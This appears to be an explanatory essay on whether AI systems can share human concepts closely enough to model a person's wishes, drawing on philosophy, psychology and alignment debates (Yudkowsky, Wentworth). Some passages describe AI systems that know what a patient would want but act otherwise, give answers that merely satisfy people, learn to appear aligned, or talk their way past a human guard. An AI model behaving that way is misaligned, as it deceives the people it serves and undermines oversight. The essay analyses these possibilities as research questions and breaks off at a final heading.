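# Can AI systems share human concepts closely enough to model what people want?

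## What it means to share a concept such as "what she would want"

People who act on someone else's behalf rely on concepts such as "harm", "consent" and "what she would want", and an AI system that does the same needs some version of these concepts. Researchers disagree about whether it can have them, how accurate its version would be, and whether there is always a single human concept for it to match. These questions belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, where most discussion concerns values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that concepts come before values, because two parties with different concepts will struggle even to state what they disagree about. In one of their examples, a child and an adult are sharing juice. A young child who has not yet grasped volume believes that a tall thin glass holds more than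 a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult may therefore fail to agree on a fair split, although both want one.

A harder case is that of a woman in her seventies who has had a severe stroke. A ventilator keeps her breathing, she can't speak or signal, and she never wrote down what she would want in such a state. Someone else has to decide whether to continue treatment. The bioethicist David Wendler told Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that by some estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. He estimates that about 20% of people have named a person to decide for them.

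Lawyers and doctors call the standard for this task substituted judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the surrogate must reconstruct what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances if she still had the capacity to decide. If too little is known about her, the surrogate falls back on her "best interests", which in practice has often meant what a reasonable person would want. Washington University in St. Louis' *Substituted Judgment* gives a slightly weaker definition, under which the surrogate chooses what they have reason to think the patient would have chosen, so they could meet the standard and still be wrong about her.

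Suppose the patient's daughter has the job, and the hospital also consults an AI system that has processed her mother's letters and medical notes. Both need the concept "what she would want". A concept lets a mind or a system group cases together and draw inferences about them. (Philosophers dispute whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects, but the daughter needs to group cases and draw inferences whichever view is right.) A concept's extension is the set of cases it covers. The extension of "treatment she would want" might include antibiotics and a week on the ventilator, but not ten years on it. Other cases are borderline, such as an operation with a one-in-ten chance of restoring her speech. People who knew her well could disagree about that operation, and the daughter could change her mind overnight. Students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories*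 (1978) similarly disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, on cases like whether bookends are furniture. A fuzzy concept is one with clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases between them.

An ontology is the full set of concepts that a person or system uses to model the world. The daughter's ontology includes "dignity" and "being a burden", while that of the hospital's bed-scheduling software may contain little beyond beds, names and dates. Current AI systems encode a concept in a representation, an internal state that usually takes the form of a long vector of numbers and has no label that an engineer can look up. Researchers can compare these vectors and check, for instance, whether "man" relates to "king" roughly as "woman" relates to "queen". Rane and colleagues caution that such a match does not guarantee that the system uses the concept as people do.

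A workable standard is that two parties share a concept to the extent that they sort cases alike and draw similar inferences. Requiring them to have exactly the same thing in mind would be too strict, because hardly any two people do. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one, another thinks of a tart green one, and they shop together without trouble. Some psychologists hold that a concept takes its content from the whole body of beliefs around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) notes that people with different beliefs might then never have the same concept. The cases used to compare concepts have to include strange ones. Someone who identifies dogs by their looks and someone who identifies them by their biology will agree about ordinary dogs but disagree about a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon.

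### Concepts without definitions

Hardly any concepts can be defined as neatly as "bachelor", which means an unmarried man. This makes it hard to give a machine a concept in the obvious way, by writing down its definition. What philosophers call the classical theory holds that every concept has a definition, made up of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Yet dozens of papers have produced no agreed definition of "knowledge" since 1963, when Edmund Gettier challenged philosophers' long-held view that it means justified true belief.

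Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gave a reason to stop expecting a concept to have a definition that covers every case. He asked readers to look for something common to everything they call a game. Chess is competitive, but patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblance. He compared them to the fibres of a thread, which is strong because the fibres overlap, though none runs its whole length. He didn't regard the lack of a sharp boundary as a defect, since "Stand roughly there" is a perfectly good instruction. In another example, someone says "Show the children a game", the listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. He is right, even though he hadn't thought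 of dice when he spoke. Anyone who reads a patient's old remark about "not wanting to be kept alive" must likewise decide whether it applies to a situation the patient may not have considered.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's suggestion experimentally. They chose 20 members of each of six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). The furniture, for example, ranged from chair to telephone. They then asked 400 students to list attributes of these items, with a minute and a half for each item. Four of the categories had only one listed attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of these shared attributes did little to distinguish the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things. The more attributes an item shared with other members of its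 category, the more typical people had rated it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

The same lists may explain why people still feel that a definition must exist. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. For clothing, the figures were 21 and zero. Rosch and Mervis suppose that a person who hears "clothing" thinks of trousers and shirts, notices how much they have in common, and assumes the same is true of the whole category. Their method could not prove that no definition exists, because students working quickly leave some attributes out. They also grant that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining attribute. Narrower categories such as "chair" and "car" were more uniform, with many attributes common to all their members.

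According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wittgenstein's point about family resemblance was that people impose whatever definition suits their purpose at the time. The encyclopedia warns against turning his idea into a new rule, on which anything with enough game-like features counts as a game. Judging by similarity alone also gives the wrong answer about the altered dog, which even children insist is still a dog. Most psychologists now accept that people use typical features, remembered examples and background theories, the encyclopedia says. A programmer could not easily write all that down as conditions for "game", let alone for "harm".

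This means we can't give a machine such a concept by defining it. Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI safety, started there in 2015, asking how an AI could act on concepts such as well-being that nobody can rigorously define. But people learn "game" without a definition. They hear some games described, are told that "this and similar things" are games, and go on from there. Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings and found that people most easily learned the strings with the most family resemblance to their category. Machines can learn undefined concepts as well. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how researchers taught simulated robots to do backflips without defining a backflip, by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. Mitchell doubts that the method would work for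 "kindness", because such concepts depend so heavily on context. People want an assistant to be truthful, for example, but also to keep a confidence.

Examples also have a weakness, because the same examples can fit several concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and no amount of further pointing would rule any of these out. Rane and colleagues compare this with an image classifier that was given correct examples of wolves but learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind them. Human learners nearly always conclude that "gavagai" means "rabbit". Whether a machine would likewise learn the human concept of "what she would want" depends on why humans reach the same interpretation, which is much of what the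 researchers disagree about.

### From "electron" to "what she would want"

Some concepts are harder to share than others. "Electron" is the easiest case. All electrons have the same mass and charge, and physicists anywhere in the universe would find the same particles. A cup is also a physical object, but the category is useful only because humans have hands to lift cups and mouths to drink from them, and there is no sharp line between a wide, shallow cup and a bowl. Physical facts settle very little about what counts as a "marriage". After a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment, a registrar will say that the marriage ended and a priest will say that no valid marriage ever existed, though they may agree about every event in the couple's life.

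Whether something is "easy to understand" depends partly on the reader, since the same page of algebra can be easy for one person and hopeless for another. People who call an explanation easy are usually judging by their own minds without noticing. A concept is mind-dependent if its boundaries depend partly on facts about the mind of the person using it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, calls such concepts "reflective".

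"What she would want" depends on one particular mind, the patient's, though the daughter may try to work it out by asking what she herself would want in her mother's place. The patient may want nothing at all now, so the concept refers to a hypothetical situation, which somebody has to specify. Her answer could differ depending on whether she is imagined awake for an afternoon with all the facts, or after a year of getting used to disability. The philosophical literature on dementia centers on a similar choice. A woman who prizes her intellect declares that she does not want her life prolonged once her intellect is gone; later, with dementia, she enjoys gardening and music and no longer holds that conviction. Ronald Dworkin gives authority to the earlier self, while Agnieszka Jaworska gives it to the present one as long as she can still value things. Others doubt that a hypothetical of this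 kind can settle the decision. *Interpreting surrogate consent using counterfactuals* (1999) recounts that Edward Wierenga wants to replace substituted judgment with the patient's best interests, while Dan Brock defends substituted judgment.

The usual remedy is to specify conditions, such as having relevant knowledge and time to think, and to define an informed preference as what a person would want under them. Until someone specifies the conditions, neither the daughter nor the AI system can be simply right or wrong about what the patient would want.

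Along this scale, a learner gets less help from facts that hold regardless of people. It needs to know more about human bodies, then human institutions, then human minds, and finally one person's mind in a situation that may never occur. Concepts further along the scale are not necessarily fuzzier. "Cup" has many borderline cases, but everyone who knew the patient may be sure that she would refuse a treatment she had already refused three times. An outsider can still learn a concept that depends on someone's mind, because what people say and do is evidence of what they want.

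### Failing to have a concept, and failing to act on it

Suppose the AI system recommends years on the ventilator and the daughter objects that her mother would have hated it. Their disagreement has at least three possible explanations, and people arguing about AI often confuse them.

The system may be unable to acquire the concept, even with more data, because nothing in its ontology corresponds to a wish that a person would have under conditions she is not in. Or it may have acquired an inaccurate version, and treat "what she would want" as "what most patients agree to" or "what her daughter would approve of". These differ from what she would want only in some cases, so the error could go unnoticed for a long time. Or the system may model her wishes accurately and still recommend a ventilator she would not want, because its training rewarded keeping patients alive. Similarly, a nephew might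 know what his aunt would want and still advise the doctors against it because he stands to inherit if they do otherwise.

The word "share" here concerns whether a system can acquire the concept and how accurate its version is. The nephew fully shares the concept with the daughter, and so does a machine that correctly predicts the patient's wishes but disregards them. The problem there is motivation or control. Yudkowsky likewise separates his doubts about steering a machine towards any chosen goal from his doubts about its concepts. A chatbot's good answers about a patient's wishes are evidence against the claim that it cannot acquire the concept, but they don't show what it would do if it had charge of the ventilator.

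### Four views

Yudkowsky holds that the boundaries of the concepts that matter most for human values depend partly on how the minds that use them work. On this view, a machine that worked differently would draw those boundaries elsewhere or lack the concepts altogether, even if it understood electrons as well as any physicist.

In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth defends the natural abstraction hypothesis that a wide range of capable learners in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts. He thinks the structure of the world largely determines which concepts they form, so any system that models the world well should share many human concepts.

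Sotala holds that machines could learn human concepts from people, whether or not the world favours those concepts, if they form concepts by mechanisms similar enough to human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) sets out, but only partly accepts, the stronger claim that any system that has learned a human language has thereby acquired the ontology that comes with it.

Wittgenstein comes closest to the view that there is often no single concept to share. He compared searching for definitions in ethics to drawing a sharp outline for a picture whose colours run together, where any outline would be as right as any other. If "what she would want" is like that, neither the daughter nor the AI system has a single correct version to learn.

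## The view that these concepts depend on having a human mind

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put this view much more strongly in 2022 than he did two years later. In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of 43 obstacles to surviving advanced AI, he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Nobody could interpret the numbers inside GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and he thought that even someone who could would find little that translated into human thinking.

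Yudkowsky gives no argument for this in item 33, but he gives part of one in item 32. He wrote that words show only the surface of human thought and that the underlying processes aren't in any dataset, so a system can't learn them by imitating text. A machine that had processed all the stroke patient's letters would have what her mind produced, but not the processes that produced it. He made an exception for a system powerful enough to figure people out for itself, though he no longer considered that imitation.

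In Yudkowsky's 2024 version of this view, how far an AI's concepts overlap with ours depends on the kind of concept. He gave it in a comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post in which Wentworth tried to find the one belief behind most of their disagreements. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap on concepts to do with actions and the uses of things, and least on mind-dependent concepts such as "easy to understand". People judge ease by effort, and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead track how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem, or only whether it can predict the thing at all. He allowed that some match might still turn up, because "easy to understand" may be general enough. He counts human values and corrigibility (an AI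 system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off) as heavily mind-dependent.

Martin Randall, another commenter, said the two statements differ starkly. Yudkowsky did not present the comment as a change of mind, though he has said he isn't particularly happy with the 2022 list. The graded version is the one worth testing because it specifies where to look for differences between human and AI concepts.

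Supporters of the view also need a reason to count values among the mind-dependent concepts. Eli Tyre, who had asked for examples in the same thread, pointed out that an observer can describe what a species of animal values much as one describes its other behaviour. One answer was that much of what people value for its own sake is their own states, such as being happy or free of pain, and having some control over their future. If a robot's goal is to minimise the amount of blue in the world, that goal involves the robot itself only if some of its parts are blue. The patient's wishes about the ventilator, by contrast, concern what it would be like for her to go on living in that condition.

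### Predicting people without resembling them

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She may become good at acting drunk, but she doesn't become drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore steer it away from drunkenness. They argue that training a language model to predict the next word in human writing is similar, and gives no reason to expect that the model will come to resemble the writers.

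They also offer an explanation of why people find each other comparatively easy to predict. To guess how Alice will act when she is angry, a person can let part of himself get angry and see what he would do. This works because he and Alice have the same basic brain structure, so he can use his brain as a template for hers. A language model has no such template. It starts out nothing like the people it has to predict and must learn about them from scratch. On their account, the most effective way for it to do this won't involve the model first becoming angry itself.

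This is a good argument that a machine could predict anger without being angry, but a poor one that it would lack the concept of anger, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it to claim that. The actress knows how Alice and Carol behave differently after four drinks, and she can predict what either will do next. So she shares the concept of drunkenness with the people in the bar, even though she is sober. The 2025 text assumes that machines will get good at predicting individuals but leaves open which concepts they will use to do it.

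### A machine that predicts people without human concepts

Wentworth is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but he still gives a probability of perhaps 10 to 20% that AI systems will have alien concepts. If they do, he thinks most technical plans for making AI safe would fail, because instructions are made of human concepts. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of "human" into the machine's internal language would be too long to fit inside the machine. In the case he considers more realistic, the translation would fit but be so long that engineers would need very high precision to instil it.

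A commenter said he couldn't see how a system able to talk to people could fail to grasp their concepts. Wentworth answered with a toy model in which an AI simulates the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic entities of modern particle physics. The simulation contains every particle of every person, but the AI's reasoning never uses the concepts "person" or "wish".

The commenter replied that the AI would still have to think in human terms to hold a conversation. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that it could compute what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, then make the one that led to the outcome it was built to reach. It could pass an exam by predicting how the grader, as a physical system, would mark each answer, without working out what the questions meant. If the daughter asked it about her mother's ventilator, it could give an answer that satisfied her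 without ever considering what her mother would want.

A problem arises when someone gives such a machine a goal. If it were told to run a company "in a way that we would accept, after a ton of deliberation", it would have to turn "company" and "accept" into conditions on quantum fields. Those conditions might match the human words in every ordinary case but not in strange ones, especially where no human was present to accept or refuse anything. *The AI is the model* describes the same problem with a man called Charlie who wants to go to the gym. Charlie doesn't want any particular arrangement of atoms. To find out what he wants, an AI system must model him as someone with intentions, and it then needs "go" and "gym" at the same level of description, because he wants them at that level.

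Wentworth, arguing Yudkowsky's side, could see nothing that would push a machine to use human concepts. He argued that a training signal ultimately depends on some physical outcome, and the simulator predicts physical outcomes better than any human concept can.

The most obvious answer is that no computer anyone knows how to build could simulate a hospital ward particle by particle. A real system must take shortcuts, and treating people as agents who want things is a very good one. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves observe that efficient reasoning about a complicated event doesn't usually involve simulating it in detail. Training on text also pushes a system toward human terms. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, noted that a simulator that had to predict a philosopher's next word would have to read words out of its simulated philosopher repeatedly, so it would get constant practice translating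 between its own terms and human language.

Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build the simulator, but the example shows that a system could in principle predict people without having human concepts. It doesn't show that a machine with limited computing power would probably lack them, though such a machine might find shortcuts that differ from the human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* argues that the pressure to save computation weakens as systems grow more capable, and that there may be better concepts than the ones people use.

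That paper ranks the risks differently from Yudkowsky. It rates divergence as most likely in theoretical physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, and unlikely for dogs and tables, once a system can pick them out reliably. On this account, "electron" could be among the first human concepts that an advanced system replaces. The paper also describes concepts that people invent for some purpose, such as "pawn". Many different pieces of wood can be pawns, and nobody would think of grouping them together before inventing chess. "Consent" may be another such concept, in which case a machine might never form it without already having some grasp of what people use it for.

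### Whether an outsider could see the pattern

The philosopher John McDowell made a similar point about values in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). The paper argues against philosophers who split a value judgment into a factual classification of something and an attitude towards it. If they were right, someone could learn the classification alone. An outsider to a moral community could learn which actions its members call by some term of praise, and apply the term correctly to new actions, without even trying to understand why the members admire them. McDowell doubted that this is always possible, because the actions may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognize without doing so.

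Nurses on a hospital ward might call a gown that won't close at the back "undignified". They might also use the word for a doctor who discusses a patient in front of her as if she were absent, or for cartoon stickers on an old man's walking frame, though the same stickers might be fine on a child's. An outsider couldn't predict the next case from a list of fabrics, voices and stickers, but someone who understands what it is to mind being treated as less than an adult can easily apply the word to new cases. McDowell accepted that two situations can't differ in value without also differing factually, but he denied that the factual differences must form a category recognisable in factual terms alone.

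This gives Yudkowsky's view the argument that item 33 lacks. On this argument, any learner could find the patterns in fabrics and voices, but only one who understood a certain human concern could see the pattern in what people call "undignified". But McDowell asked only that the outsider try to understand the concern, and did not insist that he share it.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn a moral word from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases, largely in agreement with other speakers. If those cases had nothing in common at the factual level, it would be a mystery what the learner had picked up, since a finite mind can't memorise an endless list. They concluded that the learner must be tracking some pattern, even if no one can state it.

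The reply is strong against the idea that there is no pattern at all, but it is weaker evidence that an AI system could learn the pattern, because all those successful learners were human. A child who learns "undignified" brings her own experience of embarrassment to the examples, and the pattern she tracks may be something like "what makes people like me feel this". Simon Blackburn, who answered McDowell in the same 1981 volume, made the related point that the things people find funny may have no feature in common except that people laugh at them.

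There is a real regularity in what people find funny, but it depends partly on the audience. A machine that examined only the jokes might miss it, while one that also had records of who laughed, when, and what they said about it afterwards would have information about both the jokes and the audience. How much it could learn from such records without a sense of humour is an empirical question.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

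People blind from birth offer a test of whether understanding a concept requires the relevant experience, because they have never seen colour. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke expected that they might memorise facts such as "marigolds are yellow" but would not understand colour. Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have found that people born blind may not know such facts but do understand much about colour.

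*Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny, compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. Yet when sighted people were asked to describe the animals, they found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people should have known colour best if they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. The blind participants' answers suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they judged that bats have a texture like other mammals and a shape like birds.

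Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested understanding of colour as well as knowledge of colour facts in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars are. They also reasoned in similar ways about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. The blind participants had acquired an understanding of colour that Locke thought they couldn't, despite missing some of the facts he thought they could learn.

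The same holds for words about seeing. In *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (2019), Bedny and other colleagues asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The blind participants distinguished between verbs of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", much as the sighted ones did, and they also distinguished verbs of looking from verbs of touching.

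Blind people still don't know what red looks like, and they can't sort a new pile of socks by colour without asking someone or using a device. Their concept of red supports many of the same inferences as a sighted person's, but they need help to apply it to new cases. An AI system might be in a similar position with "undignified". It could reason well about dignity in general and still need to ask a person whether the stickers on the walking frame were a kindness or an insult.

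People blind from birth are an imperfect comparison for language models because they lack one sense but have the rest of a human mind, including a body, other senses, and the same interest as anyone else in whether a banana is ripe. A language model lacks all of that, and researchers have found larger mismatches between such models and people on features that involve the body. However, a model can learn from far more text than any person could read. The studies of blind people refute the claim that nobody can have a working concept of something without the experience it is based on, but they don't show how much of a human mind could be removed before the concept stopped working.

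### Objections from human differences and from human science

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, pointed out to Yudkowsky that no two brains are the same, so two people will attach somewhat different concepts to "be helpful" or "don't betray Eliezer". He asked whether a person who gave orders to a much more powerful person would therefore be doomed too, even if the powerful one sincerely tried to obey.

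Another commenter answered that human brains share roughly the same architecture, so we should expect serious mismatches only between very different people, such as a typical person and someone who, through a genetic quirk, does not suffer. Kokotajlo concluded that humans and machines then differ in degree, and asked how much difference is too much, but nobody in the thread gave a figure. Randall added that a deaf person will have thoughts about electrons but a somewhat different set of concepts for acting in the world, and that someone with dissociative identities may have no concept that quite matches another person's "myself".

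Yudkowsky can answer Kokotajlo's question by accepting that people differ and saying that machines differ far more. But the question still makes it hard to maintain that a concept is either shared or lost. The daughter isn't her mother, and she has never had a severe stroke. Using her own mind as a template will help her in the many respects in which the two are alike and mislead her in the others. A system without that template would lack this help, but it would also avoid the particular mistake of assuming that the patient wants what it would want itself.

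David Jilk, also in the thread, argued that a mind too alien to grasp human values would be too alien to understand much else. If its concepts had nothing in common with human ones, it couldn't understand scientific books or equations, so it would have to redo centuries of experiments, which take time however fast it computes. It would also understand people too poorly to manipulate them, and might not recognise that they could unplug it. If it shared enough human concepts to avoid these problems, Jilk thought, it could build on them to understand human values too.

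This counts against the 2022 claim. It counts less against the 2024 claim, since a system could share "electron", learn physics from human textbooks and still have nothing that matches "dignity". Dukakis partly addressed this problem by suggesting that a system without "easy to understand" might be bad at talking its way past a human guard, because it would offer arguments too complex for the guard to follow. A machine that can persuade people needs an accurate model of what they find clear and what they care about. So the systems that Yudkowsky fears most are also likely to have some version of these concepts, unless they can persuade people purely by simulating physics.

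### What an outsider could still learn

One commenter in the same thread observed that any mind-dependent concept can be rewritten as a statement about the person who uses it. "This proof is easy to understand", said by a human, becomes "humans can follow this proof with little effort". The second sentence has no hidden reference to the speaker, so a machine that has never felt effort could discover that it is true, just as a zoologist can find out which smells attract moths. Human values depend on human minds in the same way, so they are part of psychology, and an outsider can learn about them.

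Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher, thinks capable systems would have good reason to learn these concepts. Anything that predicts events involving people must predict the people, and he expects an efficient model of people to include what they want as a fairly explicit variable. He thinks, with less confidence, that the same holds for what people would want after further thought. A system can better predict someone's failed attempt to explain what they would value if they had thought harder when it has worked out the answer they are trying to give. He compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer.

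Yudkowsky's own list gives this some support. In item 21 of *AGI Ruin* he argues that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, while nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. A machine's estimate of what a patient would want is a belief about her, so training can correct it to the extent that her words or actions reveal her wishes. In item 20 he warns that people who rate an AI system's answers make systematic errors, and that the concept that best predicts their ratings will include those errors. A system that learned from the daughter's reactions might therefore learn very well what the daughter would approve of, rather than what the patient would want.

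Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later. He agreed that no AI would use "easy to understand" internally as a human does. But he thought, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" may well be a natural concept for any mind that has to model humans. He also considered the matter less urgent than Yudkowsky did, because the first jobs he would give a powerful AI are in science and engineering and shouldn't require many such concepts. That reason doesn't apply to a system meant to help with the ventilator, where the whole task is to model a person.

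*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AI systems have to understand what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" at a very early stage. It accepts that a system could understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but argues that early understanding makes them more likely to shape the system's motivations. Evolution could not shape human motivations through a concept of "inclusive genetic fitness", because no early human had one.

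Yudkowsky's view is strongest for situations outside human experience, where there are no human reactions to learn from. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, Conitzer explores such situations by imagining people who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. If the people only do tasks that ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, they never study disease and can do nothing when an epidemic destroys the colonies. In a later scenario, the people have advanced science and a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. After some controversy, the council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

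The council members are devoted to the ants and know more about them than the ants know about themselves. But nothing an ant has ever done bears on relativistic travel. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want in that case has a meaning, and if it doesn't, learning more about ants couldn't answer it.

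## The view that the world itself fixes the concepts

Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, which starts from the mind that uses a concept, the natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the thing the concept is about. An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. The *Natural Abstraction* page on the forum LessWrong gives Wentworth's usual statement of the hypothesis, which is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. He claims that the summaries containing this information are the concepts people ordinarily use, and he expects other learners to converge on them.

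### Trees, friends and human values

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, explains the idea with the example of a tree. Someone looking at a tree from across a field can't tell where any particular molecule is, because the air in between obscures such details. The information that reaches the observer is roughly what the word "tree" conveys. A learner with limited capacity therefore does best to keep that summary and ignore the molecules. Wentworth thinks this is why several kinds of neural network, trained only for predictive power, have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

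Wentworth hoped that the same would hold for human values. If networks store values as simply as they store trees, an engineer who wants a machine to serve those values has a representation to point to, which a particle-by-particle simulation wouldn't provide. He argues that this could work even if human values are a jumble of rules of thumb left over from evolution, because a tree is a jumble left over from evolution too. He expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. In August 2020 he gave a probability of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

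Wentworth was much less hopeful about the next step, getting a system to act on that representation. Suppose engineers train a system on the daughter's ratings of its advice. A system that already has a concept of the mother's wishes might use it to predict the ratings, but only if the ratings are accurate enough to identify that concept and too noisy for the system to learn how the daughter arrives at them. He allowed that no level of noise might meet both conditions. Assuming the representation exists, he gave this step a 10 to 20% chance of success, and he gave the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that had learned to appear to do what people wanted.

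Wentworth has since said that the 2020 essay separated two claims poorly. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. These might include trees, friends and pain. He later raised his probability for this claim, together with the hypothesis itself, to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether "human values" as a whole is a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so widely between cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

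One reader offered him an analogy with shapes. Most civilisations would have a concept of a sphere. Hardly any would think of the exact outline of a human body without having met a human, but any that dealt with humans regularly would soon need a shorthand for it. The concept of "what she would want" is much more like the body than the sphere. The claim worth defending is that a machine that deals with people will form this concept, though nobody should expect that of a machine that studies only stars.

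### When two learners' concepts are sure to translate

Quine's "gavagai" puzzle was about the meaning of one word, but he raised a similar problem for whole theories. Two theories can make exactly the same predictions while describing quite different things behind the observations. If so, the daughter and an AI system could predict the patient equally well even if their concepts were unrelated.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when different agents' concepts are guaranteed to converge. They think that concepts converge a good deal in practice. Babies, for instance, learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have already done most of the work of picking out candidate meanings. Researchers had no proof that concepts must converge, and Wentworth and Lorell give one for a certain kind of concept.

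Their proof involves two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. For example, in a sealed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, X₁ could be the position and speed of every molecule in a portion on the left, and X₂ the same for a portion far away on the right. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂. But each explains the observations with a latent, which is a variable that the learner doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent, A, may look nothing like Bob's latent, B.

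Both latents have to meet a condition called mediation, which for Alice is

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).

In words, once Alice knows A, she learns nothing more about the right portion by studying the left. Temperature meets this condition. Hot gas on the left is a sign of hot gas on the right, but someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about the molecules on the right from the path of one molecule on the left.

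The second condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice's latent. It requires that either observation alone be enough to work out A, so that

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature meets this condition too, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either portion. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

If Alice's latent A is natural, it must be a function of Bob's latent B, whatever B is. Because B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once B is known, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these always equal A, so A is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. The value of B therefore determines the value of A. Bob's model contains enough information to work out the temperature, even if he has never thought about it.

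No weaker condition on Alice's latent would give her this guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every latent Bob might use. Bob could track every molecule on the left, which makes B the same as X₁. This latent mediates, since someone who already knows everything about the left portion can't learn any more about it. He could instead track every molecule on the right. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If she used the temperature together with the speed of one molecule on the left, her latent would still mediate, but Bob couldn't recover that molecule's speed if he tracked only the right portion.

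When both learners use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell show that the guarantee then weakens gradually. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always agree on it. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips are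 enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases lie that close to one half.

The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about twice that uncertainty, 0.12 bits, about the majority result. So if Alice sorts coins into "heads-heavy" and "tails-heavy" while Bob thinks in exact biases, her concept translates into his with little loss, and problems arise only for borderline coins. Her concept doesn't account for everything the batches have in common, so it isn't a natural latent. For example, two batches from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time will both contain about 900 heads, and "heads-heavy" doesn't convey that. But for translation in this direction, it is enough that her concept is nearly redundant and that Bob's mediates.

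### Applying the conditions to "what she would want"

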